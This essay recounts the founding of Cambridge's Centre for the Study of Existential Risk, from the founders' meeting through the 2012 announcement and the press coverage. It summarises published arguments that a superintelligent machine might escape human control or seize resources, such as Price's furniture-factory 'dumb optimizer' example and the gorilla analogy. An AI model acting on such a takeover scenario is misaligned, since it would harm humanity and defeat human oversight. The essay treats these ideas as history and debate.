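# The founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 to 2015

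## Research on human extinction before the Cambridge centre

Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) study threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and look for ways to reduce them. Since 2023 the centre has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. As of July 2026, the institute's website listed it alongside the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

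The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. They had begun discussing it the year before, and they had no premises, staff or long-term funding for it when they announced it. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to the centre's *About us* page. Research on human extinction had begun earlier, and by 2011 the field had a small literature, some of it by Rees, and a small institute at Oxford.

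### Existential and global catastrophic risks

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave "existential risk" its usual definition in a 2002 paper, as a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In their early texts, CSER's founders mostly used the term for such threats from human technology. A global catastrophic risk is a threat of very serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would survive it.

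An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an existential risk. A smaller one whose dust spoiled the world's harvests for two years and starved hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors' descendants might eventually rebuild. Nuclear war is harder to classify. A war between the largest nuclear powers would be a global catastrophe on almost any account, but it would be existential only if the fighting and the hunger that followed killed everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to recover. The same laboratory technique for engineering a pathogen to spread more easily or kill more often could lead to either outcome, depending on how many people survived the disease.

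The second half of Bostrom's definition also covers cases in which nobody has to die, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Some scholars have since objected that the threshold is too high, because it excludes genocide and other mass suffering that humanity survives, and they prefer the broader term. In its 2015 grants and job advertisements, CSER used a third phrase, "extreme technological risk", for possible catastrophic risks from technological advances. This phrase specifies the cause but leaves open whether anyone would survive.

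Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks that humans can, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

### Good's machine and Rees's odds

The classic argument that an ultraintelligent machine might be dangerous comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes dated 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence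 far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Nearly all the later worry concerns that proviso. Good himself seems to have been more hopeful than afraid. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He gave only about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages to the machine and its value, and spent most of the rest on information retrieval, the brain and the nature of meaning.

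The argument has a gap that people still dispute. One round of improvement follows from the definition, but an explosion needs many rounds, and each new machine must find the next improvement nearly as easily as its predecessor did. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, progress slows down. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is a strong word for a claim about how hard future engineering problems will be.

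Rees, a cosmologist and Royal Society professor at Cambridge with a reputation for caution, published *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) in 2003. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he said it grew out of talks he had been giving for years on arms control, the environment and the responsibility of scientists. He added that he was not an expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, admitted that a cosmologist's viewpoint might seem incongruous, but he believed that the new century's technology might threaten civilisation.

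In the book's most widely repeated sentence, Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50" that our present civilisation on Earth would survive to the end of the century. Readers soon took this as a claim about the species. The Hay Festival's notice for his talk that summer, *Our Final Century*, gave "our species" a fifty-fifty chance, and the book's own subtitle, *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, made the mistake easy to make. By the distinction above, if civilisation fell and people later rebuilt it, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Separately from these odds, Rees did warn of the larger risk. In a passage quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists* column, he said that malice or misadventure with new technology could foreclose life's "human and post-human future".

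They were also a judgement that no data could confirm or refute at the time. Tickell, reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, wondered whether Rees was right and said he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense once people recognise a problem. Rees told Vision that he was not predicting the end of the world. For CSER's later history, the exact figure matters less than the fact that a respected Cambridge scientist had argued publicly, nine years before the centre was announced, that this was a serious subject.

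### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was the closest thing CSER's founders had to a model. Much of what is known about how it operated internally comes from people who worked there. Its longest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is by Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, who warned readers that his account would not be unbiased.

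FHI owed its start to James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned philanthropist. Bostrom was already in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when they met. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and then made his case to the university's fundraising office. The details are hazy twenty years later, and the story passed down among FHI's staff gives much of the credit to a lucky seat at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

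FHI probably could not have raised its money from ordinary academic funders. Sandberg points out that they prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. The sums Sandberg reports are small by the standards of a laboratory. Martin's money reached FHI through the interdisciplinary school at Oxford named after him, and came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £186,000 a year. In the early years it supported only three salaried researchers besides the director. In 2011 the school awarded FHI another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000.

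Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to the insurance company Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. He does not list the European Union, which funded FHI's first major project, so the percentages are probably approximate.

That project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics of human enhancement, which had little to do with extinction. FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre took the part on improving mental abilities. FHI's researchers delivered the reports they had promised and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more. They also produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that a fair number of these may have served the grants more than FHI's mission.

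The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied catastrophic risks alongside its other research. In 2008 it held a conference on the subject, and Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. FHI's members had discussed the danger of artificial intelligence for years, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired researchers in technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

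Researchers could also do such work outside a university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a donation-funded American charity, was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky held no university post, although he spoke at FHI's 2008 conference. An independent charity can hire whom it likes and spend gifts as soon as they arrive. However, it has no nearby departments of biologists or lawyers and no long-established reputation to reassure sceptical scientists or civil servants, and many academic funders give grants only to universities and similar institutions.

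### How a university acquires a research centre

The University of Cambridge's *Pro Vice Chancellor Research Appointment Brief* (2024) describes six academic Schools, each a grouping of faculties and departments, and stresses how much autonomy the departments and even individual academics have. This autonomy lets people start new work, such as research on human extinction, without the university's leadership first deciding that Cambridge should do it.

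A new centre usually begins when academics who already hold posts propose it and lend it their names and some of their time. A department or an existing institute then agrees to host it, which means giving it an address, running its payroll and accounts, and answering for it to the rest of the university. CSER's host was to be CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The academics also apply to outside funders. If they succeed, the university signs the contract and uses the money to employ researchers for a fixed term. When the grant ends, the jobs generally end too, unless somebody has found another grant.

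Some centres have firmer standing. The University of Cambridge's ordinances, its internal laws, make the Centre of African Studies independent of any faculty or department. The centre has its own committee of management, under the General Board that supervises the university's academic work. Procedures for approving centres differ between universities. Under the University of Essex's *Policy and Procedures for Approving and Monitoring Centres*, for instance, proposers submit a form through their heads of department to a research committee, which advises the bodies above it.

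A donor with money ready still needed the university's approval. Under the University of Cambridge's 2014 ordinances, the Vice-Chancellor, who heads the university, decided whether to accept a gift, with advice from a committee on benefactions.

A research institute's host can matter as much as its funder, as the later history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows. By Sandberg's count, FHI staff read and wrote 308 emails before they could use one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. A large part of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new appointments and then stopped them. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI was also partly at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before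 he became CSER's founding executive director, wrote in a comment that Ough quotes that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

### Seed funding and restricted grants

Seed funding and restricted grants both matter in the founding of a centre. Seed funding is early money for setting up an organisation and applying for grants. It covers things like an administrator's salary, a website, a first workshop and the months it takes to write a good application, but not a research programme. Ough uses the term more loosely in calling Martin's gift to FHI a "seed grant", since that money paid researchers from the start. A restricted grant may be spent only on the project and the kinds of cost named in the award. If a funder awards a university two years of a biologist's salary to study engineered pathogens, the centre cannot spend the money on an administrator or on a philosopher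 who works on AI, even if it needs them more.

A new centre therefore needs seed money first and restricted grants second. Without seed money it may have nobody free to write grant applications, and with only seed money it has an office but no researchers. A centre that wins a restricted grant must also do the work the grant was awarded for. One FHI member complained about this in an online comment that Sandberg quotes, saying that because FHI lacked unrestricted funds, it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do work that its researchers thought less important. The member worried that private donors would see that work as a reason not to give.

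## How the three founders came together, 2011 to 2012

CSER grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, was sharing the ride with Jaan Tallinn and asked him what he was working on. Tallinn replied that he spent a lot of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against artificial intelligence. He thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

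The main source for the taxi ride is *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price 2013), an essay Price wrote for the New York Times about a year and a half later. He was seeking support for the centre by then, and the ride makes a good opening, so he may have polished the story. According to CSER (2021), the two men discussed global catastrophic risk in general, but in Price's earlier, first-hand account they talked about AI.

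Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries. If Tallinn meant the comparison literally, he put his chance of dying this way at around one in five. Price added that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic.

Price did not explain why either of them was in Copenhagen. The likeliest occasion is Setting Time Aright, a conference on the nature of time held by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) from 27 August to 1 September 2011. Participants sailed from Bergen, Norway, to Copenhagen on a chartered ship. Time was Price's speciality but not Tallinn's. However, the guest list was unusually broad because, as *Time Is Out of Joint* (Carroll, 2011) explains, two groups planning almost the same conference had decided to join forces. A participant's blog post, *FQXi conference 2011* (2011), lists Tallinn among those present and mentions several other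 people with an interest in AI. Price's attendance remains unconfirmed, so the conference is only a good guess.

### From Skype to the Singularity Institute

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father with a government job let a few bright children use mainframe computers. He has a background in physics and ran a video-game company for about ten years. The moderator who introduced his 2012 talk *Why Now?* at a conference on machine intelligence credited him with helping to create the file-sharing program Kazaa in 2000. By some estimates, Kazaa carried more than half of all internet traffic at its peak. Skype followed in 2003. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 Popular Science profile, he developed Skype's back end and cashed in his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005.

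In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years with the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellect in many areas. Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other articles and posts. Tallinn spent most of a year reading them and became convinced that superintelligent machines might exterminate people or dominate them as people now dominate apes.

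In April 2026, Tallinn told Stephen Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, how he had read Yudkowsky's essays. Many were on a blog that Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson, in no useful order and with long comment threads. Tallinn wrote a program to collect the essays and sort them by date. It marked the links worth following and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Tallinn concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, so he emailed him, and they met in 2009. The date when Tallinn first read the essays is less certain than the profile suggests. He told Hsu that it was 2007 or 2008, when he was still at Skype but starting to look for something else.

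The meeting, in a bakery café in Millbrae, California, lasted four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn had understood the ideas in detail, which he found very rare. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He also began travelling to give talks on the danger and meet people who might work on it. He told Hsu that he had found the first ten years of this fascinating, partly because he got to talk to philosophers.

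He had come to the subject through a blog, a self-taught theorist and a small American charity. None of them had much credibility with computer science professors, which is one plausible reason why a businessman who already funded such research would also want a centre at an old university. It also suited him that the centre covered many risks. In 2018 he told Popular Science that CSER's other subjects, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people drawn in by a danger they already accepted would stay to work on the one he feared most. It is unknown whether he already thought of the centre this way in 2011.

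### Price and Rees

Price had spent his career on other questions, directing the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney and writing *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, a book on the direction of time. *Huw Price*, a biographical note from the Berggruen Institute, traces his interest in existential risk to "a chance encounter with Jaan Tallinn". Price knew the idea of an intelligence explosion before he got into the taxi, but he wrote that he had never met anyone who thought it so pressing, let alone anyone "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

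Tallinn seems to have impressed Price more by who he was than by any new argument. That was a reasonable basis for a philosopher with no expertise in AI to start taking an idea seriously, but not for deciding whether it was true. Tallinn had built software for millions of people, which made him a good judge of whether an argument about programs was coherent. It gave him no special knowledge of how soon anyone could build a thinking machine, and AI researchers disagreed widely about that.

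Price's new post was the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. He noted in the essay that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. Price already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, who had argued in *Our Final Century* that new technology might bring down civilisation.

Rees had come to the subject through nuclear weapons. CSER traces his involvement to his student days in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British movement whose first president was Russell. In the 1980s he took part in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. He came to know Joseph Rotblat and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's later funders, Rees said such men had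 felt obliged to do all they could to control the powers they had helped unleash. He thought scientists in other fields now needed the same attitude. From 2005 he moved away from full-time research and spent five years closer to government as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He repeatedly pressed Cambridge to do more on large policy questions.

In the same interview Rees explained why biology worried him more than nuclear weapons in one respect. Nuclear weapons need large, special-purpose plants that inspectors have some hope of finding, while dangerous work on pathogens needs small equipment that many university and industrial laboratories already own. He expected the world to enforce rules on this work about as well as it enforces drug and tax laws. Governments and terrorists with definite aims have mostly avoided biological weapons because nobody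 can predict where a disease will spread. This unpredictability would not deter the person in Rees's worst nightmare, a fanatic who thinks there are too many people on the planet and does not mind which of them die. Rees thought a machine takeover was possible but rather remote, so his priorities were very different from Tallinn's.

Rees also argued that a small research centre would be worthwhile. He said that only a few dozen people at most were thinking about extreme risks, while huge numbers worried about plane crashes and carcinogens in food. If a centre could reduce the probability of a catastrophe by one part in a thousand, he argued, it would more than justify its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster with a 10 per cent chance of happening this century would kill a billion people. Reducing that chance by a thousandth, to 9.99 per cent, would save 100,000 lives on average,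 for the price of a few salaries. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can observe a change that small, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a centre had achieved it.

Price thought he might serve as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles". He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake the hand of the man who kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. Price then skips ahead in his account ("to fast forward a little") to the three of them setting up a centre. He doesn't say when Rees and Tallinn first met or which of the three first proposed a centre. More than a year passed between the taxi ride and the announcement.

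Price continued to see himself as a go-between. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation he called himself an "enabler" and described the work as "academic engineering", meaning building communities of researchers who could tackle such problems. Few philosophers of time would have had reason to meet both of the other founders, and only someone with a Cambridge chair could turn an acquaintance into a proposal to the university.

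### The case in the New York Times

Price's essay appeared on 27 January 2013, two months after the announcement. He used the term "existential risk" only for technological dangers, the ones he called "our fault". He granted that asteroids and volcanoes could also wipe us out, but said that scientists had studied them comparatively well and that they were arguably minor next to the technological dangers. Most of the essay is about AI, the danger that had drawn him to the subject, and his argument about it has three steps.

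1. *Human intelligence is an accident of biology.* Evolution produced it under tight limits. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, survive a life of movement and danger, and run on a modest supply of food. Mutation and selection also had to be able to reach it in some tens of millions of years, from the brains that existed at the start. A different set of limits might have produced a different sort of mind, or a much more powerful one.
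2. *Our success depends on it.* Human intelligence has stayed at about the same level for many thousands of years. Price compared it to Mount Fuji, a peak on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. From its height we dominate nearly every other species, and its particular shape is bound up with our sense of who we are.
3. *Technology is likely to bypass the limits.* People may alter their own minds, or build machines that do what brains do, only faster and better. Either would change the height and shape of the mountain or raise new mountains beside it.

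The one thing that has stayed fixed throughout human history would then start to change, in ways we are badly equipped to understand. Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that we would come through in reasonable shape, and he thought that was reason enough for concern, though he did not claim that disaster was certain. He also thought it unclear who "we" would be afterwards, since the survivors might be people living under superior machines, people with enhanced minds, or something that merely thought of itself as descended from us.

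The claim about technology was the one he expected readers to dispute, and he answered three objections to it.

He gave a pragmatist's reply to people who complained that nobody could say what intelligence is. He said they should look at what it does, which is, crudely, to let us control our environment better than other species can. We can then ask whether machines could do that better than we do, without using the word "intelligence". A critic might object to the word "control" instead, but machines already control things in an ordinary sense, as when they drive cars. This is his most successful reply, because the danger he had in mind does come from what a machine can do, whatever we call it.

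Other critics held that minds differ in some fundamental way from computers. Price was willing to suppose that no machine would ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but asked why that should stop one from running the planet more effectively than we do. His example was an automated furniture factory, one of the "dumb optimizers", or machines with simple goals, that people who worry about AI often discuss. The factory finds that it can increase its output enormously by seizing resources on which human life depends. Price's reply assumes that a machine could understand the world well enough to seize those resources while still lacking whatever the critics think only minds possess. Someone who believes that any kind of understanding requires that missing quality would reject the assumption.

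The remaining objection was that AI had often failed to live up to its hype. Price had a two-part answer, which he also meant to count against the supposed difference between minds and computers. The first part, "the blow to the head", was that biology produced human intelligence with matter inside the skull, which anyone can inspect, so people could in principle find out how it works and do the same artificially. He conceded that the task might be too hard for the foreseeable future, or that biology might already have reached some kind of maximum. In the second part, the "blow from below", he asked doubters what level they thought machines could reach, such as that of fish or early mammals, and what biology did next that no machine could do; he had no idea what the answer could be.

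A critic might fairly reply that not knowing where a barrier lies is weak evidence that no barrier exists. Still, the objection from AI's poor record has lost more force over time than the others. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation four or five years later, Price said his prediction that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology had become a lot less controversial.

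### How much the argument supports

Price had not yet seen a strong case for being "quite as pessimistic" as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He gave no figure in the essay, but in the later interview he roughly estimated that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, each carried a "non negligible" existential risk this century of somewhere between nought and 10 per cent. The bottom of that range would, however, be negligible. He added that he was a philosopher, and that most of his estimate came from talking to people who knew more. Tallinn has since become reluctant to give a number, but he told Hsu that if he stopped working on the problem altogether, humanity would be "80% doomed or something".

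AI worried Price more than synthetic biology did. He expected AI's effects to be either very good or very bad, with little in between. He thought synthetic biology was likely to bring many ordinary benefits, such as new antibiotics, with a small chance of catastrophe.

In the essay he drew the modest conclusion that it is sensible to consider what happens if intelligence does escape from the head, and whether anything can be done to favour good outcomes. The three steps alone are not enough to support that conclusion, though it does not depend on accepting Tallinn's odds.

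Even if people could copy the brain in principle, they might do it in thirty years or three hundred. Price wrote that he saw no good reason to think it would not happen "in time scales we could reasonably care about", but that is not a reason to expect it soon. Someone who thought such machines were centuries away could accept the whole argument and leave the work to later generations. Price gave a better answer in his interview. He said that expert opinion ranged from about thirty years to well beyond the next century, and that one of the sceptics was Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science who nevertheless supported the centre. If the sceptics were right, the world would merely have prepared too early, which is less harmful than preparing too late.

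The size of the possible loss matters too, and in the essay Price conveyed it mostly by asking readers whether they would bet their grandchildren's lives. That question has force, but it applies to any disaster that nobody can rule out, and no university can study them all. In his argument, AI differs from other dangers because it might surpass people in the ability that lets them deal with all the rest. In the interview he gave a further reason to single out extinction, which he credited to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A disease that killed everybody, rather than 98 per cent of humanity, would also prevent all the people who might have lived later, possibly many billions of them, though most people see little difference between the two outcomes. How much this adds to the loss depends on whether one thinks that people who never exist lose anything, or that the world is worse without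 them, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that research would help. Price supported it with a comparison from Tallinn, who likened the work to wearing a seat belt. We think it sensible to wear one even though the risk of an accident is low and seat belts occasionally make things worse. But we know from many crashes that seat belts help on average, and in 2013 nobody had comparable evidence about research on existential risk. Tallinn later became less sure. He told Hsu that some technical research on AI safety had helped others make AI more capable, and that it is much easier to be certain of having an effect than to be certain that the effect is good.

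This is still enough to justify a small research group, which could start by finding out whether the worry was sound and whether anything would help. Anyone who wanted to spend much more, or to slow the technology down, would have needed estimates of probability and timing that Price did not offer. He was also arguing only about AI, and the case for studying engineered diseases rested on Rees's concerns. Some of the centre's sympathisers saw little connection between AI and engineered diseases. Price mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria, released by accident or on purpose, and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

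### Three visions and three shortages

Tallinn recalled that the founders also wanted different things from a centre. He was speaking at an internal panel for CSER's tenth anniversary, which CSER summarised on its website in December 2021. One vision was a centre with strong links to the British government, another was a centre that would increase the subject's influence in the world at large, and a third was a place for "hardcore", in-depth thinking and academic research.

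The summary does not match each vision to a founder. Links to government were probably Rees's vision, since he sat in the House of Lords and had long wanted Cambridge to advise ministers more. The other two are harder to assign. Price described his own role as building communities, though as a professor of philosophy he seems the obvious champion of in-depth research. Tallinn wanted more people to take AI seriously, but he also seemed drawn to research. He had spent most of a year reading a single author's essays, and he called the Future of Humanity Institute "the most interesting place in the universe".

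The three aims can support one another, since ministers are more likely to listen to a centre that has produced good research. They also compete for the same people's time. A researcher who spends a month briefing civil servants has a month less to write papers, which usually matter more for getting the next academic job. CSER later wrote all three into its mission, but at the anniversary panel its staff were still discussing how to divide their time between ordinary academic work and influencing policy.

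Tallinn told the panel that in 2011 the field was short of funding, talent and reputation. Academics needed all three, he thought, before they would have the confidence to "bet" on the subject. Without money there were few jobs to attract good researchers. Without good researchers the subject had little chance of earning respect, and without respect it struggled to raise money from academic funders. Tallinn could pay the first costs, and Rees and Price could lend scientific standing and a Cambridge affiliation, but the researchers would have to come from elsewhere.

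These recollections come from a celebration ten years later, as reported by the centre itself, and they closely match what CSER by then believed it had contributed. Some evidence from nearer the time supports them. In January 2013 Price described the issues as "seriously understudied" and admitted that worry about catastrophe had an image problem. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, founded seven years before CSER, had only recently begun to hire researchers in technical AI safety.

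## The announcement of November 2012 and the press reaction

Price, Rees and Tallinn agreed to found a centre the first time all three met. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, writes that Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge so that the three could meet. She does not date the visit, but it was probably before the end of April 2012, because people outside Cambridge had heard of the project by then.

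### The first website

The project first appeared in public as a website for "The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk". Price told Hebden that the site went up in June 2012, though he was recalling this nearly three years later. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, reports that word had reached the forum in April. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, wrote the two-sentence April notice, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*. He thought that good people were involved but that the results would depend hugely on who was chosen to run the centre. His readers already knew that Nick Bostrom had joined, so the founders had probably put at least some names online by then.

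In the December 2012 version of the site's short statement of aims, the three founders wrote that they wanted to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its scientific reputation, towards ensuring that our species has a long-term future. They were developing a prospectus for a centre and looking for money, and they invited readers to offer support and join a mailing list. The dangers they named included biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Hebden credits Rees with the breadth of subjects.

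The founders admitted on the site that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, and argued that this was itself a cause for concern when so much was at stake. The uncertainty was a good reason to fund research, which was all they were asking for at this stage, although it did not make a disaster more likely.

The site also listed advisers, with a separate heading for those at Cambridge. The Cambridge advisers included David Cleevely, a telecommunications entrepreneur who had helped to set up the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Bostrom was the best-known adviser from outside Cambridge. The founders did not say what an adviser had to do, and the role seems to have involved little more than lending a name. Price later told Hebden that they had deliberately chosen extremely well-respected people to counter any impression of flakiness, and an eminent adviser could help with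 that just by being listed.

One LessWrong reader was not pleased to see Bostrom's name, worrying that if the same few people advised every organisation in the field, the organisations would all share the same blind spots. Muehlhauser replied that Bostrom was one of his greatest causes for hope. Without someone like Bostrom, he expected the centre to be an ordinary academic department that chased status and funding and produced almost nothing useful. Another reader pointed out that academics often do good work to gain status and funding.

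### The university's news release

On Sunday 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge published a news release titled "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". It began with a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer who had come together "to propose" a new centre. The centre was still a proposal at that point, and the release contained no opening date, address or budget, and no claim that the university had approved anything.

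The centre was to study cases in which technology might pose "extinction-level" risks, "from developments in bio and nanotechnology to extreme climate change and even artificial intelligence". The word "even" suggests that the writer expected readers to find AI the oddest item on the list. Yet eleven of the release's twenty paragraphs are mainly about AI, and the other dangers are only mentioned. The writer opened with Good's ultraintelligent machine, wrongly placing his paper in New Scientist instead of the academic series *Advances in Computers*, and then described Price's meeting with Tallinn. Price is the only founder quoted directly. Rees, who was more worried about biology, appears as the author of two books and the man to whom Price introduced Tallinn. Someone who read only this release could reasonably have concluded that CSER would mainly study AI.

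Price's reasons for worrying about AI were much the same as in his New York Times essay two months later, but in the release he and Tallinn also appealed to Moore's law, which says that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years. They argued that the complexity needed for thought has a fixed upper limit, since a brain fits inside a skull. The complexity of computers keeps rising, and they thought it would be irresponsible to assume that it will never pass that limit. Doubling every two years amounts to about a thousandfold increase in twenty years, but only in hardware. A computer with as many working parts as a brain still needs the right program, and Moore's law can't be used to predict when anyone will write it. Price and Tallinn did stress that their projections were uncertain.

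Price also asked readers to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species, as gorillas do. Gorillas are going extinct, he said, not because humans are hostile to them but because "we control the environments in ways that suit us". He was simplifying, since poachers kill gorillas too, but habitat loss is a real part of their decline, and people don't clear forests out of malice towards apes. The comparison answers people who assume that a machine must be angry to be dangerous. It does not show how machines would come to control the environment. It also leaves out an important difference, which is that people will design the machines and may be able to make them care about what happens to us, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans turned out.

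### Robots in the headlines

News outlets around the world reported the story within two days. Hui (2012) opened the Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, by asking whether computers could become cleverer than humans and take over the world, and soon mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Price told her that people tended to regard the worry as "flakey", but that it was dangerous to dismiss it when nobody knew how serious the risks were or how soon they might arrive. He wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community".

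The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture from *The Terminator*, although its second sentence gave the founders' wider list of dangers. The BBC credited AFP with remarks by Price that also appear word for word in Hui's story for a different agency. Either Price had given both agencies the same lines or somebody had confused the two agencies.

Among eleven news reports of the launch, eight had intelligent machines in the headline or the opening sentence. Besides those by the Associated Press and the BBC, they were:

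- The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?*
- Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*
- Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for ‘terminator studies’* (2012)
- TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse*
- The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012)
- Maclean's' *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*

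The other three led with the wider range of risks. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), in New Scientist, listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. UPI's *Study of risks to humankind proposed* (2012) and a press item that CSER kept on its website both included, near the top, the word "proposed", which most of the others had dropped.

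A reader of the November LessWrong thread did a similar count at the time, using sixteen stories that betterthanwell had linked to. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only the New Scientist story had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One person chose the sixteen stories, so the proportions are rough, but they are consistent with the other count.

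Google News listed 119 sources for the story that day. The news had spread widely, but some outlets had relied on others' reports rather than looking into it themselves. UPI took its report from The Register, a British technology site. Millennium Post, an Indian newspaper, relied on the Daily Mail, and The Next Web on the BBC. Details changed as the story spread. Fox News reported that the centre would study the "four greatest threats" to humanity, with nuclear war replacing nanotechnology on the list.

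Journalists added the Terminator references themselves. The films do not appear in the university's release, though its writer noted that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. The release's heavy focus on AI also made robots the easy choice for the press. Even a short piece that Rees wrote for the Guardian ran under a Terminator heading, although, according to a LessWrong reader, it contained no science fiction and was more concerned with other dangers.

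Within days, several people complained about the press's focus on robots. Wendy Grossman welcomed the project in her net.wars column *Robot wars* (2012), but remarked that everyone seemed to be focusing on one threat out of many. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, contrasted a string of robot headlines with "the real story", a plan to explore threats to human survival in general. A long article in the Sunday Times caused more annoyance. Muehlhauser said it contained serious errors, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at Bostrom's institute, FHI, wrote on LessWrong that his colleagues were not too impressed. He asked readers to notice that the article's more controversial statements were the journalist's own.

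Rees, one of the centre's founders, took the coverage cheerfully. He told Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios, part of New York's public radio station, that he had been amazed by the "generally positive response", and agreed that pictures of robots had made it a good story. She suggested that the press covers dangers according to how much mayhem they could cause, however unlikely they are. Rees accepted this and used it to argue for the centre. He said academics could work out which risks deserved attention and correct the balance between those that most appealed to journalists, "which may be the least probable ones", and those that people were still in denial about. He hoped that the probability of a runaway computer was zero, but he did not know.

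### A sceptic's case

The most substantial criticism came from the science writer Michael Brooks in the New Statesman article *Waiting for the end of the world* (Brooks, 2012). He suspected that the founders had an inflated sense of human importance. He argued that most of humanity has survived every pandemic so far, so there is no reason to think that an engineered virus would kill everyone. He added that engineers had tried and failed for decades to make machines self-aware, and that if they ever succeeded, the machines might not want to destroy us.

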